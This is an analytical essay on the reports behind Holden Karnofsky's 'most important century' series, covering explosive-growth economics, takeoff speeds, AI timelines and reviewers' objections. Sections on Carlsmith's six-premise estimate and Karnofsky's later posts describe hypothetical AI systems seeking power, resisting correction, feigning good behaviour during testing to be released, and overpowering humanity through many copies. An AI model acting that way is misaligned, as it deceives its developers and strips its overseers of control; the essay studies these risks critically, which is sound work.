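Davidson put the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it then does so at more than a third. Multiplying these gives a little over 10%, which he meant as a minimum. His central estimate, which he said wasn't stable, was about 25% in the shorter article and about 30% in an appendix to the full report.

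The objections Davidson took most seriously concern bottlenecks. One comes from a 2017 paper by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which growth depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. He illustrates it with a cheese sandwich, which requires making the bread, making the cheese and putting the two together. If each step takes a minute and machines make the first two instantaneous, a sandwich still takes a minute. Something similar happened to farming. It became enormously more productive, but people only want so much food, so it shrank to a small part of rich economies and now has little effect on their growth.

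Davidson replied that a bottleneck may take a long time to matter. If people always want human carers, for example, care might eventually account for most spending, and growth would then be slow. But while care is still a small part of the economy, everything else could grow explosively. He also thought that in a world with very capable AI, a huge effort could go into automating whatever tasks remained.

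Other bottlenecks are physical or political. Mines can only produce ore so fast, experiments take time, governments may restrict AI, and people may need years to adjust to each new technology. Davidson noted in response that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, that a single country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough, and that bacteria can double their numbers in ten minutes. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

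This is the weakest part of his case. The equations show that growth would accelerate if AI could do every job and nothing else got in the way. But mines, laboratories or laws might get in the way, and the bacteria example is not much help in judging whether they would.

Most economists seem to have thought explosive growth far less likely than Davidson did. In a 2018 survey, experts expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would be below 6%. The survey showed them growth rates only since 1900 and did not mention advanced AI, so it's unclear whether they had rejected the argument for explosive growth or never considered it. Open Philanthropy also published outside economists' reviews of Davidson's report, some of them sceptical. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an explosion in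 American data, such as productivity and wages. Five of his seven tests found none, and the other two suggested an explosion around 2100. Davidson accepted this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not later in the century.

### How quickly could AI take over human work?

Explosive growth could follow decades of gradual automation or a sudden jump in what AI can do, and people would have much less time to prepare for the jump. Davidson's later report covers takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. According to Open Philanthropy, he asked how long it will take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate 100%. Tasks are weighted by economic value, so well-paid work counts for more.

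*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) assumed, much as Cotra had, that AI improves continuously as developers train it with more computation and better algorithms. The length of takeoff then depends on how much more computation is needed to automate the last tasks than the first 20%, and on how quickly developers can supply it. Suppose, for illustration, that full automation needs 10,000 times as much computation as automating the first 20% of tasks. If bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms together provide a tenfold increase every year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI is already doing much of the research on chips and algorithms, and this raises the yearly increase to a hundredfold, takeoff lasts two years.

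Davidson's central estimate for takeoff was about three years, followed by significantly superhuman AI in less than a year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2023). This estimate is of what AI can do, and employers might take longer to adopt it. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, describes a website where readers can enter their own assumptions.

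The takeoff report appeared after the series. It was still a draft in March 2023, about eighteen months after the last of Karnofsky's essays, when Davidson gave the talk recorded in GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The 2021 essays therefore rely on the growth report for their claims about speed, and that report does not estimate how long takeoff would last.

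### Six premises for catastrophe

Davidson cautioned that explosive growth would not necessarily be good. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take control from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that pursue goals. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a system whose goal differs from what its developers intended would have a reason to gain power and stop people from correcting it. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

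Carlsmith did not think the danger followed from intelligence alone. Some people argue that AI could control our fate because it would be cleverer than us, just as humans control the fate of chimpanzees. He replied that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He added that people will have a good deal of control over how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

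His argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. The argument has six premises, and he gave each a credence, meaning a personal probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

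| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
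| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

The first credence, 0.65, is a forecast about AI progress. Carlsmith based it partly on Open Philanthropy's other investigations, did not defend it in the report, and invited readers to substitute their own. Dividing the product by 0.65 removes this forecast and gives 0.079, or about an 8% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if such systems become feasible by then. This figure is more comparable to the 15% that the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later gave for a similar question. Davidson's estimate for explosive growth also depends on when capable AI arrives,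 and he too drew on Cotra's work for the timing. If her dates are badly wrong, both final estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Carlsmith gave the second premise a 20% chance of being false, because specialised tools might do most of the useful work without planning anything. Such tools resemble the "tool AI" that Karnofsky had recommended to the Singularity Institute in 2012.

Carlsmith found the third premise the hardest to judge and put its probability at 40%. Developers train AI to behave well by some measure they can observe, but they do not directly choose its goals or understand them. A system might behave well during testing so that its developers will release it. But this kind of deception would require rather specific motives, developers will be looking for it, and training against any power-seeking they can see might work quite well.

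If the first three premises are true, developers can build dangerous systems that look good enough to sell, and he thought it more likely than not that some of these systems would do serious harm. Smaller accidents should give some warning, but the least careful developers would probably release such systems first, and the others would feel pressure to follow. The threshold for serious harm is $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far less than the $16 trillion that Covid cost the United States, by one estimate he cites. Harm on that scale is still far from humanity losing control altogether, so he gave only 40% to the fifth premise, that one would lead to the other. He was especially doubtful of it if takeoff is slow, since people would have longer to react. Davidson later estimated that takeoff would last three years, which makes this less reassuring.

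### What multiplying does to the estimate

Multiplying many probabilities usually gives a small number, even when every step looks likely. Six premises at 80% each give only 26%. This is correct if the conclusion needs all six and the probabilities are right, but Yudkowsky has argued that people who break an argument into stages tend to get a probability that is much too low. He calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

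Carlsmith accepted that the danger was real. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the answer even if the event is no less likely. They also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises came true. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, then testing, regulation and the early warnings have all failed, and someone who forgets this will give the next premise too low a probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this last reason he treated the product of the probabilities as a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two.

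He answered that using fewer premises also has a drawback, because a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. He rewrote his own argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also rewrote it in terms of things going well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. These checks are weak, as he admitted, because he was used to thinking in six premises by then and had tried to make the versions agree.

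The bigger problem is that small changes in the premises change the estimate a lot. If each of the first five credences rises by ten percentage points, the estimate rises from 5% to 12%. When Carlsmith used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also listed reasons the estimate might be too high. Detailed stories about the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the risk with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

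In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He didn't give new credences for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had come to think more likely. The 5% had never been a stable estimate, so doubling it is less of a change than it sounds. Carlsmith said his main point was that there is a "disturbingly substantive" risk of people alive today losing control to AI, and both estimates support that.

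In 2023 Carlsmith wrote a much shorter version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, meant for an essay collection that Oxford University Press published in 2025. Other researchers took up his structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an appendix that matches its claims to his six premises.

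## How did the essays turn the reports into one argument?

Each report answers its own question, and none of the authors set out to show that this is the most important century, so Karnofsky had to connect their findings and fill the gaps between them. On Cold Takes, he summarizes the argument in five points: the long-run future will be very strange, AI could bring it about much sooner than most people think, the right kind of AI will probably arrive this century, we live in a wild time whatever happens with AI, and people alive now aren't ready. The reports mainly support the second and third. Karnofsky took the other points from elsewhere or argued for them himself.

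### A strange future, whenever it arrives

Karnofsky begins with humanity's long-term future rather than with AI. In the first essay, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, published on 13 July 2021, he admits that readers will probably suspect him of delusions of grandeur. He had been sceptical for years for the same reason. If humanity starts settling the galaxy this century, people alive today are among the first of a vast number who will ever live, and it seems suspicious to find yourself living so early.

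Karnofsky answers that less exciting views don't avoid the coincidence. Suppose that settling the galaxy takes another 100,000 years, because AI disappoints and several civilisations collapse first. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, the gap between that date and his own is narrower than a pixel. To avoid the coincidence, you have to think that our descendants will never spread through the galaxy, perhaps because travel on that scale is impossible, nobody will want it, or humanity will destroy itself first. Karnofsky puts the total probability of such outcomes at more than 50%, but he would find it strange to be nearly certain of them. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, which he takes to mean that intelligent life is extremely rare and that our species has already got past the most unlikely steps.

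Karnofsky did not need the reports to argue that we live in an unusual era. This argument addresses the objection he had raised himself in 2014, that the whole story sounded crazy. But it shows only that the era is unusual, and the era could last 100,000 years. Karnofsky concedes that someone who expects a slow future has much less reason for urgency.

So he turns to speed in *The Duplicator*, where he imagines a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies people. Copies of Google's chief executive could work at every level of the company, and copies of a Nobel-winning biologist could follow up every idea the original has no time for. The larger effect would be on economic growth, for which he draws on Davidson's growth report and Roodman's history of the world economy. He explains the feedback loop they describe with drawings of people and corn.

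Two units of food support two people. Each has an idea that doubles food production, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units, enough for eight people. Those eight people have eight ideas. Good ideas are now harder to find, so each one raises production by only half:

8 × 1.5⁸ = 8 × 25.6 ≈ 205

There is now food for 205 people, who will have 205 ideas. The first round multiplied the food supply by four and the second by almost 26, although each idea was worth less. Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly ideas lose their value. If each of the eight ideas had raised production by 19% instead of 50%, the second round would have multiplied food by about four again, and growth would not have accelerated. Karnofsky mentions in a footnote that, for growth to accelerate, the number of people has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

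Karnofsky's drawing of the modern economy shows the same few people playing with their extra corn, because more food no longer leads to more people. A duplicator, his hypothetical machine for copying people, would restart the loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas produce more resources, and the resources support more people.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky considers a real technology that might do the same, computer simulations of particular people, each living in a virtual environment. He took much of this from the economist Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em* rather than from his staff's reports. Digital people could copy themselves and run faster than biological ones. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy practise it for years at high speed and then report back. Digital people could live wherever there were computers, which would make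 it much easier for them to settle space. Whoever controlled the virtual environment could protect its inhabitants from disease and violence, or have almost unlimited power over them.

The most important idea in this essay is "lock-in", the possibility that a society could become nearly permanent. Human societies change partly because rulers die and circumstances shift. Digital people don't have to age, and a dictator could program their environment to reset itself whenever he was about to lose power. If the computers running it were light years from anyone who objected, his rule might last billions of years. The same methods could protect human rights permanently, and Karnofsky declines to say whether such a world would be good or bad.

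The series' argument depends heavily on lock-in. An explosion in technology would make this a very important century, but it would make it the most important one only if the results lasted. Karnofsky needs a reason to think they would, and none of the reports on brains, growth or timing provides one.

### Why present growth cannot last

Most readers will still feel that the world changes by a few percent a year and always will. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky tries to show that steady growth is itself a temporary oddity. He assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year, which is lower than the actual rate for the world as a whole. At that rate it doubles about every 35 years. In 8,200 years it would double about 234 times:

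1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 2²³⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

For comparison, he estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy. He takes the highest mass he could find for the Milky Way, 4.5 × 10¹² times the mass of the sun, and assumes that every atom is hydrogen, the lightest, which makes the count as high as possible. The sun's mass is about 2 × 10³⁰ kg and a hydrogen atom's is 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, so the number of atoms is

(4.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10³⁰) ÷ (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) ≈ 5 × 10⁶⁹

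Each atom in our galaxy would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Nobody could fetch atoms from other galaxies, because even at the speed of light they could not leave ours within 8,200 years.

Some readers replied that people might keep getting richer without using more material, by finding better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky had already granted that this was imaginable, but thought it would take a bigger change in human life than any in history so far. He defended the calculation at more length in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He also cites a similar calculation for energy. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, humanity would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

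Karnofsky sees three ways the present pattern of growth could end. Growth could slow to a stop, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could speed up until it hits physical limits. He uses Roodman's curve for the third, and takes its infinite output to mean that the economy would grow as fast as possible until it reached those limits. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20.

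The calculation shows that growth must slow down eventually, but it does little to establish when. After another 1,000 years at 2%, the economy would be about 400 million times its present size, and the number of atoms would still not limit it. Someone who expects ordinary growth until the year 3000 can accept every number in the essay. Karnofsky claims only that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. His argument that it is *the* most important century depends on AI.

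### What PASTA adds

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he suggests that PASTA could be several systems rather than one, with some AIs writing papers, others checking them for errors, and "manager" AIs dividing up the work. He chose the term partly to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence, since he thinks something narrower would be enough.

Karnofsky sketches how developers might build it with existing methods. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with random moves. After each game, small adjustments to its network improved its predictions of which positions lead to a win. In principle, an AI could play a game called "cause scientific and technological advancement" in which its moves were to read papers and design experiments, and human judges scored the results. Karnofsky calls this version wildly impractical and expects developers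 to train systems on many smaller tasks until the systems' combined abilities cover all of research.

Karnofsky uses PASTA to connect two reports that had little to do with each other. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative system, and Davidson described what happens to growth when AI takes over human work. Karnofsky treats Cotra's dates as the dates when Davidson's explosive growth would start. PASTA doesn't fit Davidson's argument perfectly, because that argument assumed AI that could do nearly every job, including running factories. To set off explosive growth, PASTA would have to design and organise production as well as write papers.

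The same essay contains the series' main discussion of danger. Nobody can look inside AlphaZero and find a rule such as "protect the queen", and Karnofsky expects developers to understand PASTA just as poorly. If a system is rewarded whenever it does something that happens to increase its supply of electricity, it might come to pursue electricity for its own sake, and nobody would notice the difference until it was powerful. He compares this to people, who evolved under pressure to pass on their genes but often care more about status or pleasure. Systems with such goals might deceive people, outnumber them or build better weapons. In a guest post that follows, Cotra explains why it could be hard to give modern AI systems the goals their developers intend.

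### How good does the evidence need to be?

Before giving his forecast, Karnofsky devotes an essay to the burden of proof. He thinks people react to his claim much as they would to a president who promises to unite both parties. That promise sounds implausible even to someone who can't fault the plan, because so many others have made it and failed. He tries to quantify this reaction.

Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the starting odds that any one of them is the most important are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the odds are worse than 1 in 10 million.

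Karnofsky replies that centuries are not all alike. For most of the past there were few people and hardly any technology. If there is a 10% chance that humanity launches a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century when this happens. That is still at least a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so he looks for signs that this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and researchers have been trying to build AI for only about 65 years.

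For that last point, Karnofsky uses Davidson's report on past effort. AI research is so young that the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever put into it. Davidson's central probability estimates are lower than Karnofsky's, but closing the gap wouldn't require overwhelming evidence.

Karnofsky similarly uses the growth reports to answer the objection that the world doesn't change that fast. He finds this objection reasonable, and says it makes him especially doubtful of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But Roodman's extrapolation puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, and Davidson found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. Karnofsky cites a report by Luke Muehlhauser, another of his colleagues, in reply to people who say that AI researchers have always promised too much. Muehlhauser found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and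 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate how excited people were even then. After about 1973, few experts expected human-level AI soon.

### The combined forecast

Karnofsky brings the numbers together in *AI Timelines*. The first row covers a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led. Karnofsky had discussed it in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*.

| Source, as Karnofsky reports it | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
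| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's estimate from past effort | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Karnofsky doesn't explain how he got from the first three rows to the last. A simple average of the figures for 2100 would be 57%. Giving Davidson's report about 15% of the weight and splitting the rest equally between the other two would produce two thirds, but nothing suggests that he did this calculation. He classes Davidson's report under the burden of proof, and only the survey and Cotra's report under estimates of the date.

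Outside volunteers tried to reconstruct the step in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique they wrote in 2022 for a training exercise. They fitted curves to the same three sources and combined them in several ways. Averaging the curves gave about 19% by 2036, 40% by 2060 and 74% by 2100. They judged Karnofsky's forecast consistent with the reports, but thought he should have said how much weight he gave each one. They also quoted him saying that his best guesses were similar to those in Cotra's report, so he probably started near Cotra's estimates and lowered the one for 2100 a little.

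This makes the forecast less independent than it looks in a table with several sources. Cotra thought a probability anywhere from about 2% to 45% could be defensible for 2036. Karnofsky calls her forecast the most informative he has in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his 21-minute summary of her method for general readers, but warns that it needs many uncertain assumptions. In a later post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful.

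Even if transformative AI does arrive, the century might not be the most important. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 50% chance that digital people, misaligned AI or something similar would soon afterwards replace ordinary humans as the main force in the world. If so, he gave at least a 50% chance that this new force could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy for billions of years. Multiplying gives

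2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 33%, and 33% × 1/2 ≈ 17%

He puts the chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another" at 15% to 30%, so he thought the title of his series was more likely false than true. He kept it because he thought a milder phrase would not convey how much might be at stake. The two factors of one half are also his own judgement. The reports support the two thirds, and the rest depends on his essays on digital people and space.

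### Acting without experts to ask

In the second half of *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky addresses a doubt that no estimate could remove: if this is true, why don't more experts say so? He answers that no field of experts studies the question. It involves neuroscience, economic history, philosophy and machine learning, and answering it is closer to forecasting an election than to studying politics. He doesn't think AI researchers can settle it either, and compares relying on them to asking oil or solar companies to forecast climate change.

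Karnofsky has some sympathy for readers who find the discussion small and insular, and who suspect that clever people are telling themselves a flattering story. But he disagrees with waiting until hundreds of specialists reach a consensus. As with Covid, the evidence might be available well before institutions know how to respond to it. People who ignore every claim that lacks a consensus would also never notice an important problem early.

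Karnofsky's other reason for publishing is that publicity might expose a mistake. His team first tried describing the argument to economists and AI researchers, but could not state it clearly enough for anyone to refute. They then wrote the reports and paid outside experts to review most of them, which left Karnofsky more confident. He thinks any better objections are most likely to appear once the hypothesis is well known. This is sensible, but publicity will expose a mistake only if the people who could find it think the idea is worth their time.

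### What survived from each report

Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* puts the length of Cotra's report alone at 169 pages, while *Cold Takes on AI*, Karnofsky's guide to his posts on the subject, puts the audio version of the whole series at about four hours. The table below compares each report with what Karnofsky took from it in *AI Timelines* and on the summary page, and notes where another essay gives more detail.

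| Report | Kept | Simplified | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith on the brain | Computers will soon be able to match the brain's computation | No AI model was yet even 1% as "big" as a human brain | The four ways of counting, and the wide range of answers |
| Cotra on biological anchors | Her approximate dates, and the comparisons with a brain and with evolution | Six anchors become one question: when could someone afford to train a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks? | The weights on the anchors, and the wide range she thought defensible |
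| Davidson on past effort | The central estimates for 2036, 2060 and 2100 | Probabilities of artificial general intelligence stand in for transformative AI, as a footnote admits | The formula, and the ranges, which he gives in the essay on the burden of proof |
| Roodman on economic history | Explosive growth by 2043–2065 | Infinite output becomes very fast growth up to physical limits | The poor fit with recent growth, which he mentions in a footnote to the essay on the burden of proof |
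| Davidson on explosive growth | The feedback loop, and the finding that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century | Equations become drawings of people and food | Davidson's probability of explosive growth, and his discussion of bottlenecks |
| Muehlhauser on past forecasts | Excitement peaked in 1956–1973, and people exaggerate it | A history of the field becomes a reply to one objection | His uncertainty about whether he would have believed the early critics, which Karnofsky quotes in the essay on the burden of proof |
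| Carlsmith on power-seeking AI | Links for further reading, in two of the essays | The danger becomes a few examples of AI with the wrong goals | The six premises and the probability of catastrophe |

Most of what Karnofsky left out would have made the argument harder to follow. Some of it, especially the width of Cotra's range and Davidson's bottlenecks, would also have made the argument look less certain.

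The last row is the most surprising. By the time Karnofsky wrote the series, Carlsmith had drafted his report on power-seeking AI, in which he estimated about a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070. Karnofsky cites the report in a footnote to the first essay, as a detailed set of premises that would together make the problem serious. He lists it again at the end of his discussion of PASTA, alongside some books and a magazine article. He doesn't give the 5% estimate in either place, or on the summary page or in the table of forecasts.

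The essays therefore gave readers a probability that transformative AI would arrive, but none for disaster. The closest figure is the 50% chance that something other than ordinary humans ends up running the world, which covers both thriving digital people and hostile machines. Karnofsky does not explain why he left out the 5% estimate. He may have thought it would make the danger seem small beside the rest of the argument, or that a draft was too uncertain to quote. Someone who read only the essays could not have compared the risk from AI with other risks, such as a pandemic.

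### What he asked readers to do

In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky (2021) explains why he finds it hard to say how readers who accept all this can help. Some people mainly want caution. They think the worst outcomes come from building PASTA too quickly or carelessly, and that governments and companies may have to coordinate to avoid a race. Others see a competition and care most about who builds PASTA, because an authoritarian government or a badly run company might gain enormous power from it. The second group therefore sees value in helping a favoured country move faster, which the first group considers dangerous. Karnofsky suspected that people give competition too much weight because it offers exciting things to do immediately. The right balance depends largely on how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which nobody knew.

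Karnofsky ends with a "call to vigilance" instead of the usual call to action. He asks readers to do whatever seems clearly good now and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act well later, rather than rush to do one thing and then forget about it. He says that people cheer and get to work when told their company could be worth a billion dollars, but the thought that this could be the most important century makes him feel slightly sick and want to sit down.

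For now, he asks readers only to fill in a form about their skills and interests. In his job he often looked for a particular kind of person, for example to fill a post at an organisation he funded, and he expected to need more such people. He admits that filling in a form is less satisfying than signing a petition or making a donation. Neither this essay nor the summary page asks for money or recommends a charity, which fits what he told Wiblin that summer, that people were scarcer than funds. Donors convinced by the series would have had to look elsewhere for advice on where to give.

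### The later posts on takeover

In 2022 Karnofsky began another set of posts, arguing directly for the danger he had only sketched before. "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" argued that AI systems would not have to be much cleverer than people to overpower them, because there could be so many of these systems. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. Using figures from Cotra's framework, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. "Why Would AI 'Aim' To Defeat Humanity?" explained how training by trial and error could reward a system for deceiving its developers and leave it with goals they never intended.

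These posts add a step to the argument that the 2021 essays mostly left to further reading. They also answer the common objection that society should deal with ordinary problems from AI first and leave the science fiction for later. In *Cold Takes on AI*, Karnofsky argues that if AI can suddenly speed up progress, the stranger risks may arrive before society has dealt with the ordinary ones.

By early 2023 he was also much more specific about what people could do. "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe" tells invented stories in which the world tries to prevent a disaster and fails. In the posts that followed, he advised people with an audience, people choosing a job, and AI companies. He put jobs ahead of other ways to help because, he argued, people are far better at their work than at anything else they do.

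## Did the essays represent the reports and their reviewers fairly?

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that the "most important century" hypothesis "seems to have survived all of this", meaning the reports and their outside reviews, and that he now believed it more strongly than before. A footnote linked to reviews of Cotra's report on biological anchors and of Davidson's reports on past effort and explosive growth. Outside reviews mattered because most of the evidence came from Karnofsky's own organisation, Open Philanthropy. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* notes that six of the nine pieces linked in his summary table were Open Philanthropy analyses, as he had acknowledged.

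### Should anyone give a single probability?

Four academics reviewed a draft of Davidson's full report on past effort: the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who wrote a joint review, the economist Robin Hanson, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. The draft put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 7%.

Hájek and Strasser objected to the exact figure, 7.3%. The question was vague and Davidson had made many subjective choices to answer it, so they thought a decimal place was absurd and a wider range would be better. They also raised the more radical possibility that such thin evidence doesn't justify any precise probability. On this view, anyone who settles on a single figure, whether 3%, 7% or 15%, is claiming to know more than the evidence shows.

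The final report Open Philanthropy published does give a wide range, from 1% to 18%. Some versions of the calculation went as high as 28%, and Davidson weighted the versions by intuition. In the central case, he gave 30% each to the versions that count calendar years, researchers' time and computation, and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. Hájek and Strasser were clearly right about the precision.

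Halpern called Davidson's report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive. If the aim was a single estimate, he thought the report's was probably as reasonable as any other, but he wouldn't bet money on it. He expected that ten smart people could think of considerations Davidson had missed. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.

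He also disliked using one probability to express this much uncertainty. If you have no idea how a coin is biased, you will probably give heads a probability of 1/2, just as you would for a coin you know is fair. Halpern wanted to keep a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse you do than if you had chosen the best action.

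Davidson replied with a made-up example about whether to fund AI safety research. The numbers show how good each outcome is.

| Decision | Payoff if AGI is near | Payoff if AGI is far away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investing | 3 | 0 |
| Not investing | 1 | 1 |

Suppose investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and not investing is worth 1 either way. If you give equal weight to five views, and only one of them says that AGI is near, investing is worth 3/5 = 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so you shouldn't invest. But your regret is 1 − 0 = 1 if you invest and AGI is far away, and 3 − 1 = 2 if you don't invest and AGI is near, so under Halpern's rule you should invest. If investing were worth only 1.5 when AGI is near, neither rule would favor it. Still, a donor could accept Halpern's objection to the 7% and end up spending more on AI safety.

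Hanson's objection is a more serious problem for the way Karnofsky used the report. In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), he complained about papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. He also thought Davidson's model left out too much. The model's chance of success is highest in the first year and falls with every failure, but a real technology might have almost no chance at first and a much better one later. Davidson mainly used the model to estimate the chance of early success, and Hanson thought such a simple model was more trustworthy for estimating the median date.

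For example, with a starting chance of 1 in 300, Davidson's simplest version has a median date about 300 years after research began in 1956 and gives about a 4% chance of success between 2021 and 2036. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 100 years gives about 0.5% for the same period.

Davidson thought other distributions, with inputs chosen similarly, would change his results by no more than a factor of two. That may be true, but it requires some other way to judge the chance of early success. Davidson used historical comparisons for this, which he called highly subjective.

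Karnofsky quoted Davidson's central estimates for 2036, 2060 and 2100. All three are far below 50%, so Hanson's doubt applies to each. Karnofsky did give the ranges in his essay on the burden of proof, which partly answers Hájek and Strasser's complaint.

### What the economists said about explosive growth

Davidson also thanks the economists Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl for comments on the growth report. They objected mostly to his conclusion, and two of them thought his estimate was much too high.

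Jones had co-written the 2017 paper behind one of the bottleneck objections that Davidson took most seriously. He declined to give a probability, but called 30% growth "very unlikely". He did not accept the argument that growth could rise tenfold again because it had done so before. A rise to 3% is tenfold if growth started at 0.3% but a hundredfold if it started at 0.03%, and nobody knows the ancient rate well enough to choose between them. In either case, growth rose by about three percentage points, and it has never risen by anything close to thirty.

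Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said this made him less inclined to rely on it. But he imagined two economists in 1600 arguing about whether growth could ever reach 3%, where the one who reasoned as Jones did would have wrongly dismissed the possibility.

Jones mainly argued that bottlenecks would limit how much AI could speed up growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet progress like this now adds little to growth because corn has become so cheap. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but building more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. An AI scientist might have to wait years for a bigger particle collider to test its theories. People whose skills or machines were about to become worthless would also try to stop the change.

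The two of them disagreed about how much a bottleneck costs. Suppose AI makes half of the economy's tasks infinitely productive and the other half stay as they are. Jones had calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson thought output would quadruple. A standard formula for combining the two halves is

output = (½ × a^ρ + ½ × b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a and b are what each half produces, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. Davidson used a ρ of −½. If a and b both start at 1, output is 1. As a becomes infinite, a^(−½) falls to zero, which leaves (½)^(−2) = 4. In this formula, Jones's 50% would require a ρ of about −1.7, meaning that the two halves are much harder to substitute for each other. Even with Davidson's value, 30% growth would use up the fourfold gain in just over five years. AI would then have to start improving the other half.

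By the end of the exchange, Jones was slightly more open to the possibility of explosive growth. A century of 30% growth would make people 250 billion times richer, which he found very hard to believe, but he said a decade of it seemed more plausible. Davidson defined explosive growth by its speed, so a decade at that rate would qualify.

Vollrath's disagreement was much sharper. Open Philanthropy asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI could already replace people in every task. He wrote "Like 0% low", while Davidson's answer to a very similar question was more than a third. Vollrath gave about a 20% chance to explosive growth in productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and machinery, but did not think output itself would grow explosively.

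One reason was that richer people choose to work less. If wages grew by 10% a year, someone who started work at 21 would be almost four times richer by 35 and might retire. If productivity rose by 30% while people supplied correspondingly less labour and capital, total output might not rise at all.

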